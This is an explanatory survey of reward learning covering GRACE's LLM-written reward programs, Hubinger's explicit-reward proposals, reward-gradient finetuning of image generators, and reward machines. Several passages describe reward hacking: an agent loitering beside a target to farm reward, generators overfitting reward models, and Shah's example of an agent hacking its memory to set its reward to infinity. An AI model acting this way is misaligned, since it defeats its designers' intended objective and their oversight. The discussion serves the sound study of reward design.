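3. GRACE runs each program on the recorded states and computes a score, the program's fitness.
4. It draws programs at random, favouring the fitter ones. For each, it shows the model the code, some states that the program scored badly, and the rewards it gave them. The model writes a corrected version.
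5. The fittest old and new programs survive, and steps 3 and 4 repeat. The researchers kept a population of 20 programs for 100 generations.
6. A reinforcement learning agent trains on the best program for a limited number of steps. The states it visits join the negative set, and the search resumes.

This is an evolutionary search in which the language model supplies the mutations. A neural network's reward can improve by small adjustments along a gradient, but a program's structure has no gradient to follow. The fitness of a program $r$ is the objective from adversarial IRL:

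$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_n}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{\exp(r(s))}{\exp(r(s)) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$S_e$ and $S_n$ are the expert and negative states, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes the recorded action. $D_r(s)$ estimates the probability that the state came from the expert. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is 0.5 and the program gives the state a reward of 2, $D_r(s)$ is 0.94. The state then contributes −0.07 to the fitness if it is an expert state and −2.76 if it is a negative one.

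Step 6 exposes reward programs that an agent can exploit, but it also labels the agent's successful runs as negative. The researchers used this step ten times for each simulated robot and left it out of their other experiments.

Sometimes a program separates the recorded states well but an agent learns little from it, usually because the reward comes too late. GRACE then gives the model a whole expert run with the reward at each step, and prompts it to write a program whose rewards rise steadily along the run. In a level where the agent had to open two doors, agents trained with the first program got stuck, but they solved the task after the rewards were revised this way.

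### Reading a recovered program

BabyAI is a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, such as "go to the red ball". The state is a grid of numbers that encode each object's type, its colour and details such as which way the agent faces. The model has to work out what the numbers mean from the recordings. In one early program it took 3 to mean yellow, and a later version changed this to purple.

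One of the programs in the paper went through many generations. An early version counted the task as done if the agent was within one square of the target or the target had disappeared from the grid. A later version works roughly like this:

```
reward(state, instruction):
    target = the object and colour named in the instruction
    if the agent or the target is not on the grid: return 0
    if the target is in the square the agent faces: return 100
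    d = squares to the nearest target, ignoring walls
    return 1 / (1 + d)
```

A reader can see that this program uses no coordinates, so it doesn't confuse the ball with the ball's usual position. A reader can also find a flaw. An agent that stands next to the ball and faces away from it has $d = 1$ and receives 0.5 at every step. Turning to face the ball earns 100 but ends the episode. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, waiting one more step earns 0.5 and reduces the value of the 100 by only 0.1. The best policy is therefore to wait beside the ball until the last step, which raises the return in a 100-step episode from 100 to about 138.

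No expert behaves like that, yet the program separates the recorded states perfectly, because finished states score 100 and no other state scores above 0.5. Fitness compares states one at a time, whereas Ng and Russell's stricter condition for IRL requires the expert's actions to be the best available. Still, a learning agent may never discover the advantage of waiting, and agents trained on GRACE's rewards did finish most of the simple levels.

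Potential shaping would remove the fault by rewarding progress towards the ball instead of proximity to it. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use it in FLORA, a similar system for robot arms described in *Beyond Pixels*. A language model writes a program from five demonstrations, but the program supplies only the potential, and a separate signal indicates whether the robot has succeeded. A badly written program can then slow learning without changing which policies are best. The method requires an existing way to detect success.

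Two other programs printed by Sapora and colleagues are also worth reading closely. One is for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. According to a comment in the code, negative values of feature 0 are typical of the expert and earn a bonus. But a value of −1 actually lowers the reward by 2.5, while a value of +1 lowers it by only 2. The features are numbered but not named, so a reader can't tell how much this matters without knowing what feature 0 measures.

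The other program rewards an agent for setting a timer on an Android phone. It looks for digits in the instruction and assumes one minute if it finds none. If a user asked for half an hour, the program would reward a one-minute timer, and it would read "1.5 hours" as five hours. It also gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer is running. Recordings without such requests can't reveal the first two faults, but anyone could find them by reading the code, though that means reading more than 200 lines.

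### Results with few demonstrations

The researchers tested GRACE on 20 BabyAI levels. For each level, a scripted solver produced about 500 expert runs and an untrained agent produced about 500 negative ones. GRACE received at most eight of each, and the rest formed the test set. Accuracy is 1.0 when every expert state gets a higher reward than every negative state. With eight negative runs, average test accuracy was 0.59 after one expert run, 0.70 after two, 0.81 after four and 1.00 after eight. The number of negative runs mattered less, since eight expert runs and one negative run gave an accuracy of 0.95.

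The next test was whether an agent could learn from the programs. The table gives success rates for agents trained with the true reward, with GRACE's program, and with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a relative of adversarial IRL that also trains the agent to fool a neural network:

| BabyAI task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 expert runs | GRACE, 8 expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
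| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Move two balls to the right rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several tasks with one reward function | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Agents trained on GRACE's reward programs can outperform agents trained on the true reward, because the true reward arrives only on success, while the programs also reward progress. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GRACE's programs read the grid of object codes, whereas GAIL's network learned from images.

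The researchers designed the three new tasks because the language model might have seen code for the public ones. *RF-Agent* (2026), which has language models write rewards from task descriptions, also adds new tasks for this reason. GRACE's three tasks are the best evidence on whether it infers rewards from demonstrations or reproduces code the language model has seen, and the results are not very encouraging. Agents almost always failed at two of the tasks even with the true reward, so those results are weak evidence either way. On the third, GRACE's program separated the recorded states perfectly, but agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward.

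MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the states are lists of numbers. These are the average returns under the true reward, with GPT-4o writing GRACE's programs:

| Robot | True reward | GRACE | GAIL, 10 runs | GAIL, 200 runs | Adversarial IRL, 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
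| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE did about as well as the older methods did with 200 runs, except on Humanoid, whose states contain the most numbers. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about long arrays in text. They don't state how many demonstrations GRACE had here, so the table doesn't show that it needed fewer. Each program took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

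On Android, the model had 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 each of starting and pausing a stopwatch. The researchers held back a fifth of these for testing. Accuracy again reached 1.0, but the negative runs came from other apps, such as the calculator, and a program can reject many of those just by recognising the clock app. Agents then trained on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulator. Their success rates stayed between roughly 0.68 and 0.72 with both the true reward and GRACE's. Because even the true reward made so little difference, the similar results are weak evidence that GRACE's reward is right.

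### When an engineer writes the outline

An earlier method uses demonstrations to determine much less of the reward program. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, have an engineer write a sketch, a reward program with some of its numbers left blank. In one of their mazes, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The sketch lists the events that matter and leaves blank the rewards for reaching the goal, unlocking the door, closing it, picking up the key and dropping it.

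The engineer also adds constraints. Reaching the goal must earn at least as much as any other event, and the rewards for picking up and dropping an unused key must add up to zero or less. Without the second constraint, the agent might pick up and drop the key forever, which is the same kind of fault as waiting beside the ball.

The method then looks for numbers that explain the expert's runs. Before seeing any runs, it treats every set of numbers that meets the constraints as equally likely. As in adversarial IRL, an agent trains on the set that is currently most likely, against a classifier that distinguishes its runs from the expert's. The method shifts towards numbers that lead the classifier to confuse the two.

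In the key-and-door maze, one demonstration worked as well as ten. In a harder maze, with hidden keys and blocked doors, the method needed about six. To find out what the demonstrations contributed, Zhou and Li also filled the blanks with random numbers that met the constraints. In a maze with several rooms and a key to find, agents learned fastest with the inferred numbers and slowest with the random ones. The default reward, which agents get only for completing the task, fell in between. The constraints also helped, since without them the method did only about as well as the default reward in the key-and-door maze.

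They also reused the finished programs in larger mazes, going from 8 by 8 squares to 16 by 16 in one case and from two rooms to as many as nine in another. Agents learned faster there with these programs than with the default reward, largely because the engineer had described events such as unlocking a door without specifying where the door is. The engineer's choices can also limit the transfer. One sketch rewards the agent for opening only a fixed number of doors, so it suits larger mazes only if they don't have many more doors.

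### What chooses between programs that fit

In GRACE, the language model makes these choices instead of an engineer. If the coin is always at the end of the level, recordings of CoinRun would fit both a program that rewards touching the coin and one that rewards reaching the right-hand wall. Runs from an agent training in the same levels wouldn't distinguish the two programs.

A preference for short programs rules out some candidates, such as a program that lists every expert state and rewards those. But it can't be relied on to select the program that rewards touching the coin, since a check on the agent's position is as short as a check on what it touches. As Armstrong and Mindermann argue, the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour also need not separate what they want from their mistakes. GRACE's fitness function doesn't include program length, so any preference for simple rules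 comes from the way the language model writes code.

The model would probably choose the coin, because players of platform games usually collect coins and because it is prompted to write code that works in different positions. Neither reason comes from the recordings. Sapora and colleagues describe GRACE as needing no task description. This is true of the search, but the BabyAI and timer programs receive the user's instruction as text, and much of their information about the goal comes from that instruction.

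The model's choices are sometimes wrong. In the level with two doors, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent should open them. In the task with two balls, some programs rewarded picking the balls up and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues point out that one recording of the mistake is enough to correct such a program. Somebody has to notice the mistake first, which is easier when the reward is written as code than when it is a neural network.

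*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tests a language model's guesses on objects that the demonstrations didn't include. In its main example, a person packs a paintbrush for an art class. The goal could be to pack art supplies, which would include modelling clay, or only painting supplies, which would not. The system asks a language model what distinguishes the person's behaviour from an ordinary planner's, and uses the answer to decide which new objects to treat as equivalent to the old ones. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by name, which would pair the paintbrush with a dish scrubber or a toothbrush. The guesses are therefore often good, but they are still guesses about what people usually want, and are least reliable for a person who wants something unusual.

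GRACE has had no comparable test. Sapora and colleagues did not train agents with a finished program in larger rooms, among unfamiliar objects or under different physics. The accuracy figures do show that the programs handle new layouts of a familiar level, because BabyAI generates a new layout for each run. Xu and colleagues moved their robot's reward programs to new positions, camera angles and objects without retraining. Their programs take only tracked points as input, measured relative to the objects, so they can't contain a rule such as "go to the top right corner". This design prevents one kind of wrong goal, but the designers had to know that absolute position was irrelevant.

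Code may be unsuitable for tasks that depend on what things look like. Sapora and colleagues give the example of navigating to a cat, which is hard to define in Python. A program could call a trained cat detector, but then the part that identifies cats would again be a neural network.

GRACE's search ends with a population of programs, but GRACE returns only the fittest. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) replaces overconfident single estimates of this kind with Bayesian inference. Running all of GRACE's programs on states from a new environment could reveal some of the states where they give different rewards before an agent trains there, but it would not reveal a mistake that they all share.

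## Giving the network or planner the reward function itself

GRACE recovers a reward program from recordings, but for many tasks the designers have already written the right one and use it only to compute samples. In a December 2019 forum post, *What are some non-purely-sampling ways to do deep RL?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked how else deep learning could use such a program. He wanted to avoid the ambiguity that CoinRun later demonstrated.

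### Hubinger's proposals

The most direct proposal is to put a differentiable copy of the reward function inside the network, an idea Hubinger credits to Nevan Wichers. Suppose a robot on a straight track has to choose a stopping point $x$, and its reward is $R(x) = -(x-3)^2$, which is highest at 3. Ordinarily the network outputs $x$ and a separate program computes the reward. With a copy inside, the early layers could propose several stopping points, the copy would score them, and the later layers would use the scores to choose. Because gradients can pass through the copy, the early layers can learn which points are worth scoring. If the reward is smooth, the network could also query the reward's gradient.

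In a new situation, such a network could consult its copy of the reward function, but nothing forces it to. If moving right earns the full reward in training, the network may learn to move right and ignore the copy. Matthew Barnett, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, guessed that including a copy would make the models of the time harder to train.

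Another version gives the network several copies of the reward function whose parameters training can change, perhaps after being fixed at first. On the track, each copy would compute $-(x-a)^2$, with $a$ starting at 3. This is meant to bias the network towards an algorithm that contains an objective close to the real one. Hubinger calls this version "janky". One weakness is that once $a$ can change, only the training data keep it near 3, and other values of $a$ may fit those data too.

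Designers could also look for a reward function that the network has formed by itself. They would use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal computations, to find its representation of reward, then train the network so that this representation matches the real function. But the network may not have formed a reward function. The same issue of the newsletter reports Barnett's example of a small network trained on keys and chests, which behaves as if it were maximising keys although it does no search.

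A language model could instead read a description of the reward function. Hubinger suggests finetuning one to turn descriptions in words, mathematical notation or code into good actions. The model might act well under a reward it has never sampled if it has learned from other tasks how descriptions relate to actions.

Hubinger's last proposal, added in an edit, is to let a planner learn how the world works but give it the reward function explicitly.

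### What a planner's queries leave open

Rohin Shah replied sceptically beneath the post. His reply also appears in Shah (2019), *Formalizing power and instrumental convergence, and the end-of-year AI safety charity comparison*, the newsletter issue that summarised the post. Shah doubts that an intelligent agent will have separate parts for planning and reward. Even if it does, he argues, the reward function covers every possible situation, while the planning part learns only the answers to its queries. Its plans may therefore fit any other reward function that gives the same answers.

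Shah's example is a function $U'$ that matches a normal utility function $U$, except that it gives the highest value to outcomes in which the agent hacks its memory to set the reward variable to infinity. If the planner never evaluates such outcomes, $U$ and $U'$ give it the same values. Training then produces the same planner in both cases, by the same argument that applied to reward samples.

How much this objection matters depends on when the agent queries the copy. If the planning part learned in training which plans to propose and no longer consults the copy, the objection applies in full. If the agent instead scores every candidate plan with the copy before acting, it also scores any plan to overwrite its memory, and $U$ gives that plan a low score. This protection requires the agent to predict the plan's results correctly and to apply $U$ to the predicted state of the world, not to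 the predicted contents of the reward variable. The agent could still fail to think of good plans.

Another commenter proposed reducing the ambiguity by sampling situations the agent is very uncertain about. Hubinger replied that designers may not be able to sample all the relevant situations, because they may not know what the agent will encounter after training. Training for minimax regret has the same limitation.

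### AlphaZero, MuZero and an explicit reward

A network trained end to end might not check its plans against the reward function. Designers write a planner's search procedure themselves, so they can make sure it makes this check.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, shogi and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. DeepMind gave the search the rules of each game: which moves are legal, what position each move leads to, and when the game is over and who has won. When the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result. If the game is unfinished, it uses a neural network's estimate of how good the position is.

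MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, has to learn to predict what AlphaZero's search could get from the rules of the game. One part of its network turns the current observation into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third suggests promising actions and estimates the value of a hidden state. Training adjusts all three so that the predictions match the rewards and results MuZero has received and the actions its search preferred. Vitay's course slides, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list MuZero among the methods that plan with learned dynamics. According to Vitay, these methods need fewer samples than methods without a model, but a good model can be hard to learn and planning with it can be slow.

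Hubinger's proposal falls between the two:

| | Result of an action | Reward during the search | Value beyond the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Given | Given | Learned |
| MuZero | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Hubinger's proposal | Learned | Given | Learned |

MuZero played the three board games at least as well as AlphaZero and also learned dozens of Atari games. A planner can therefore do without an explicit reward function when it is tested on the game it trained on. These results don't show how well a learned reward function works in a changed game, where an explicit one should help.

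Combining MuZero with an explicit reward function is not straightforward, because MuZero's hidden states have no fixed meaning. For example, code that checks whether a robot has reached its charger needs the charger's location as input, and it can't extract that from an arbitrary list of numbers. The designers would need a model that predicts the quantities the reward function takes as input.

A planner that looks $h$ steps ahead scores a plan as

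$$\sum_{i=0}^{h-1} \gamma^i\, r(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) + \gamma^h V(s_h)$$

where $V$ is the learned estimate of everything that comes later. Only the first part uses the explicit reward. Suppose that the grid robot learned $V$ while the charger stood in the top right corner, and that somebody then moves the charger to the bottom right. The robot starts in the bottom left, two moves away. If it looks one step ahead, moving up and moving right both score 0.729, because the explicit reward for either move is 0 and $V$ still points to the old corner. If it looks two steps ahead, going right twice scores 0.9, and no other plan scores more than 0.729. The robot drives to the charger although $V$ is wrong.

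Looking further ahead therefore relies more on the explicit reward, but also more on the learned dynamics. Michael Janner and colleagues, whose work is summarised in the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter, point out that a model's errors compound over longer predictions. They used the model to generate only short sequences, which means relying more on the learned estimates.

### Estimating a gradient with and without the reward's formula

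If the reward is differentiable, an agent can follow its gradient instead of inferring from scores alone which way to change. Suppose the policy of the robot on the track draws the stopping point $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, and training adjusts $\mu$. The expected reward is $-(\mu-3)^2 - 1$. At $\mu = 0$ its gradient is 6, so a small increase in $\mu$ raises the expected reward by about six times that amount. A learner that can't do this calculation has to estimate the gradient from samples.

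The score-function estimator, on which policy-gradient methods rely, needs only the value of the reward:

$$\hat{g}_{\text{score}} = R(x)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} \log p(x \mid \mu) = R(x)\,(x - \mu)$$

The score-function estimator moves the mean towards points with positive rewards and away from points with negative ones, in proportion to the reward. The "score" in its name is the derivative of the log-probability, not the reward.

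The pathwise estimator differentiates through the reward. It writes the sample as $x = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that doesn't depend on $\mu$, and applies the chain rule:

$$\hat{g}_{\text{path}} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\, \frac{\partial x}{\partial \mu} = -2(x - 3)$$

With $\mu = 0$, three possible samples give these estimates:

| Stopping point | Reward | Score-function estimate | Pathwise estimate |
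|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 16 | 8 |
| 0 | −9 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

The score-function estimate has the wrong sign at 1. The reward there is better than at the other two points, but the learner can't tell this from one negative reward. The pathwise estimate is positive at all three points because it uses the slope of the reward, which rises toward the best point on the right.

Both estimators have a mean of 6. The squared score-function estimate averages $E[x^2(x-3)^4] = 258$, so the estimator's variance is $258 - 6^2 = 222$. The pathwise estimate equals $6 - 2\varepsilon$ and has a variance of 4. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward lets the score-function estimator compare each reward with a typical one. The best baseline here is −12, which reduces the variance to 78. To estimate the gradient with a standard error of 0.5, a learner needs 16 samples with the pathwise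 estimator, 312 with the score-function estimator and the best baseline, and 888 without a baseline.

The pathwise estimator fails if the reward has steps. Suppose the robot gets 1 for stopping beyond 3 and 0 otherwise. The reward's slope is zero at every sample, so the pathwise estimate is always zero, although the true gradient of the expected reward is about 0.004. The score-function estimator is still correct on average. The charger reward on the grid also has steps, so its gradient contains no information.

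When a reward isn't differentiable, designers can sometimes write a substitute that is. For example, the usual JPEG compression software isn't differentiable, so Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used a differentiable version to train a generator to produce images that compress well. Where the reward comes from a physics simulation or another black box, designers have to train a differentiable approximation, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. This takes more data and adds a new source of error, even if the original reward was accurate.

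### Differentiating a reward model to train image generators

Researchers now test reward gradients mainly on image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of about 50 steps, guided by a text prompt. Flow-matching models, a newer type, work similarly. The reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's judgements of images. The LAION aesthetic predictor, for example, was trained on 176,000 ratings from 1 to 10, and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) on 798,090 choices between pairs of images.

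One training step works as follows:

1. The generator turns noise and a prompt into an image.
2. The reward model scores the image.
3. Backpropagation computes how a small change to each value in the image would change the score. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the result as a "gradient image", because it has the same format as an image.
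4. Backpropagation continues through the generator's steps to its weights, and training shifts the weights to raise the score.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so step 3 yields that many derivatives, while ordinary reinforcement learning would use a single score.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, compared their method, AlignProp, with DDPO, a policy-gradient method. They trained a generator with each method, using the aesthetic predictor as the reward and animal names as prompts, and tested them on new animals. The original generator scored 5.64, DDPO 6.82 and AlignProp 8.71. With HPSv2 as the reward, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score that took DDPO about 23 hours on the same hardware. People comparing image quality preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82.4% of the time. Clark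 and colleagues reported that their method, DRaFT, reached high aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning.

The main technical difficulty is the length of the chain of denoising steps. Backpropagation through one step of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 gigabytes of memory, so 50 steps would take about a terabyte. Prabhudesai and colleagues reduced the total to 15 gigabytes by training only small added matrices and by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all. The gradient can also grow or shrink at every step. If each step multiplied it by 1.2, it would be about 9,100 times larger after 50 steps.

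Most methods therefore send the gradient through only part of the chain. ReFL, the earliest of them, uses a single step, typically one of the last ten in a schedule of 40, according to *ImageReFL* (2025). Clark and colleagues found that using only the last step used computation most efficiently. Prabhudesai and colleagues chose the number of steps at random, up to 50, and got an HPSv2 reward of 3.30, compared with 2.91 for one step. The two groups trained differently, so their results don't show which choice is better in general.

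More recent methods shorten the chain in other ways. *LeapAlign* (2026) replaces it with two long jumps. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowBP, which first generates the image and stores every step without computing gradients. It then reruns a few chosen steps with gradients and treats the rest as constants, so the gradient passes through at most one of the factors that make it explode. On three image generators, FlowBP's variants did better than earlier gradient methods on most measures, many of which were scores from reward models.

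### When the score rises and the images get worse

A reward model only approximates the intended objective, which here is images that people like, so its gradient can push the generator toward images that score well but that people don't like. When Prabhudesai and colleagues sent the gradient through all 50 denoising steps, the generator produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data. Clark and colleagues saw their images improve at first and then converge on a few similar ones with high scores.

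In another experiment, Clark and colleagues rewarded the generator when an image classifier mistook its pictures of bears, dogs and mice for cats. The finetuned generator kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures. The gradient had pushed the generator toward changing texture, which the classifier relied on too heavily.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, measured how far scores and human judgement can separate. They trained the generator FLUX with several methods, all using HPSv2.1, and had trained annotators judge images for 500 prompts:

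| Method | Uses the reward's gradient | HPSv2.1 score | Share of images judged excellent | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | – | 0.289 | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 0.298 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 0.296 | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | No | 0.297 | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | Yes | 0.294 | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | Yes | 0.289 | 29.4% | 5.3 |

The first four trained versions all raised the score but lowered the share of excellent images. DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method, did so without reward gradients, so the problem is the reward model, not the use of its gradient. The gradient methods had the same effect with far less computation.

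Shen and colleagues introduced both Direct-Align and SRPO. Direct-Align lets the gradient reach early steps. SRPO builds on Direct-Align by changing the reward. It scores the same image twice, once with a wanted word such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. For example, HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, but if a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores, it cancels out. Direct-Align alone did no better than the older methods, so most of SRPO's improvement must come from the changed reward. The added words also give the generator some information about what its designers want that the original score did not.

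Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, try to make the gradient itself more trustworthy. They suspect that generators exploit sharp peaks, where a tiny change to an image raises its score a great deal without making it look better. Their method replaces an image's score with approximately the lowest score among slightly altered versions of it:

$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\, \frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

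Under the flattened reward, an image that scores 0.9 but drops to 0.2 after a tiny change counts for less than one that scores 0.8 and stays near 0.8. The method also applies a similar change to the generator's weights. On one set of prompts, AlignProp raised the HPSv2.1 score it trained on from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered the score given by PickScore, another reward model, from 20.55 to 20.21. With the flattened reward, the two scores rose to 32.02 and 21.53.

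Agreement between two reward models is better evidence than a high score from one, but the two models may share faults. Kim and Sim had only 17 people judge the images, which they consider too few for firm conclusions.

Simpler precautions limit how strongly the generator is optimized for the reward. *LeapAlign* stops rewarding an image once its score passes a threshold. Clark and colleagues had the most success with shrinking the changes made by finetuning after training ends, which moves the generator partway back to its original state. Designers can also stop training early, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this does not address the cause of the problem.

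### What gradients reveal about unvisited situations

Even if the reward function is exactly right, its gradient at a point describes only small changes around that point. This does rule out some rivals. The robot on the track receives −9 at both 0 and 6, which would fit a constant reward of −9. The slopes of 6 and −6 at those points do not. But consider a function that differs from the robot's reward only beyond 10:

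$$R'(x) = R(x) + 100 \max(0,\, x - 10)^2$$

$R$ and $R'$ have the same values and slopes up to 10, but at 12, $R$ is −81 and $R'$ is 319. Training moves the policy's mean from 0 to 3, and even then the chance of drawing a point beyond 10 is about one in a trillion. The robot therefore learns the same policy from either function, with or without gradients.

Gradients could help with the moved charger, but only if they include the right derivative. Suppose the robot's reward is $-(x-c)^2$, where $c$ is the charger's position, and the charger was always at 2 in training. A rival function, $-(x-2)^2$, rewards closeness to that place whatever happens to the charger. When the robot stops at 0, the two functions compare as follows:

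| | Closeness to the charger | Closeness to the place |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −4 | −4 |
| Derivative with respect to the robot's position | 4 | 4 |
| Derivative with respect to the charger's position | −4 | 0 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two goals. It is a form of decoupled feedback, since it describes the reward in situations where the charger has moved slightly. The pathwise estimator doesn't use it, because the robot's policy controls only where the robot stops. Image generators likewise learn from the derivative with respect to the image, not the prompt. A designer who has the reward function's code could add this derivative to the training data or evaluate the function with the charger somewhere else. But the designer would first have to suspect that the charger's position mattered.

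## Reward machines: showing the agent how its reward is computed

The grid robot's charger reward has no useful gradient, but the code that computes such a reward can still help an agent if it shows that the task has stages. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed that programmers show the agent this structure. An agent that receives only the reward values has to discover by trial and error that it must fetch a coffee before delivering it, even though the programmer has already written this into the reward code.

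The programmer writes the reward in a restricted form, called a reward machine, that a learning algorithm can process. The agent reads this instead of ordinary source code.

### The office example

An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid that represents an office building. Two squares have coffee stations, one is an office, and several have decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The agent picks up coffee by entering a station's square. Its task is to bring coffee to that office without breaking anything.

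A reward machine is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$. $U$ is a finite set of machine states, which are the stages of the task. The machine starts in stage $u_0$ and stops when it reaches a final stage in $F$. It moves between stages in response to events, such as "coffee" or "decoration". A separate piece of code, the labelling function $L(s, a, s')$, takes each step in the building and returns the events that occurred. Given the current stage and these events, $\delta_u$ determines the next stage and $\delta_r$ the reward.

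The machine for this task has two stages besides the end:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no coffee yet | Coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Decoration | End | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Anything else | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$: carrying coffee | Office, with no decoration broken | End | 1 |
| $u_1$ | Decoration | End | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

This is a simple reward machine, which outputs a number. In the general form, each stage has its own reward function, which could also penalize a robot for the force it applies, for example.

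Suppose the agent first enters the office without coffee. The labelling function returns "office", but the machine stays in $u_0$ and the reward is 0. The agent then reaches a coffee station, which moves the machine to $u_1$, again with a reward of 0. When the agent enters the office again from the same square as before, the machine ends with a reward of 1. In another episode, the agent fetches coffee but then crosses a decoration, and the machine ends with a reward of 0.

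In the successful episode, the agent made the same move into the office twice and received 0 the first time and 1 the second. No reward function $r(s, a, s')$ can return both values, so the reward depends on history. If the agent's state includes both the square and the stage, the two moves become different transitions, one from $(s, u_0)$ and one from $(s, u_1)$, and the reward becomes Markovian. Any standard algorithm can then learn the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues use such an agent as their baseline. It observes its current stage but does not use the rules for the other stages.

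### Learning about a stage the agent is not in

The method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) does use those rules. After every real step, it works out for each stage what the reward and the next stage would have been if the machine had been in that stage. The agent learns from all of these experiences.

Suppose the agent stands in the square to the left of the office without coffee and moves right. All entries in its Q-learning table are 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The one step gives two updates:

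| | Stage before | Reward | Stage after | Entry for "right" in that square and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real experience | $u_0$ | 0 | $u_0$ | $0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0) = 0$ |
| Counterfactual experience | $u_1$ | 1 | End | $0 + 0.5\,(1 - 0) = 0.5$ |

Later steps spread this value backwards to other squares in stage $u_1$, so the agent learns the way to the office before it has ever held a coffee. The baseline agent learns nothing about delivery until it has fetched a coffee and then reached the office by chance.

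Carrying coffee doesn't change how the agent moves, so the step from $s$ to $s'$ was as likely in $u_1$ as in $u_0$, and each counterfactual experience has the right transition probability. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that CRM with a Q-learning table converges to an optimal policy, under the usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Their 2018 algorithm, QRM, keeps a separate table for each machine state but makes the same updates. QRM can also learn several tasks in the same building at once. With three tasks whose machines have 4, 4 and 5 states, one step updates 13 tables.

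CRM is a form of decoupled feedback, since the agent learns in one stage what a move would have earned in another. It learns this only for moves it has actually made. The agent gets no such information from a room it never enters, because it has no transitions or events from there.

### Subtasks and automatic shaping

Reward machines also divide a task into parts. In hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), the agent learns a separate policy for each move between stages, such as "get coffee" or "take it to the office", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. If a task requires both coffee and mail, the agent can learn to fetch whichever is closer first.

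HRM can learn a worse solution than CRM because each lower-level policy finishes its own part as fast as possible. Suppose one coffee station is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the agent and 6 from the office. The "get coffee" policy goes to the nearer station, so the delivery takes 15 steps instead of 11.

The third use of the structure is automatic shaping, which computes extra rewards from the machine alone by potential shaping. The algorithm pretends that the agent can trigger any event it likes in a single step. With a discount factor of 0.9, stage $u_1$ is then worth 1 and stage $u_0$ is worth 0.9. The potential of each stage is minus this value, and the potential of the end is 0. This gives the following extra rewards:

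| Step | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Staying in $u_0$ | $0.9 \times (-0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09$ |
| Picking up coffee | $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.9 = 0$ |
| Staying in $u_1$ | $0.9 \times (-1) + 1 = 0.1$ |
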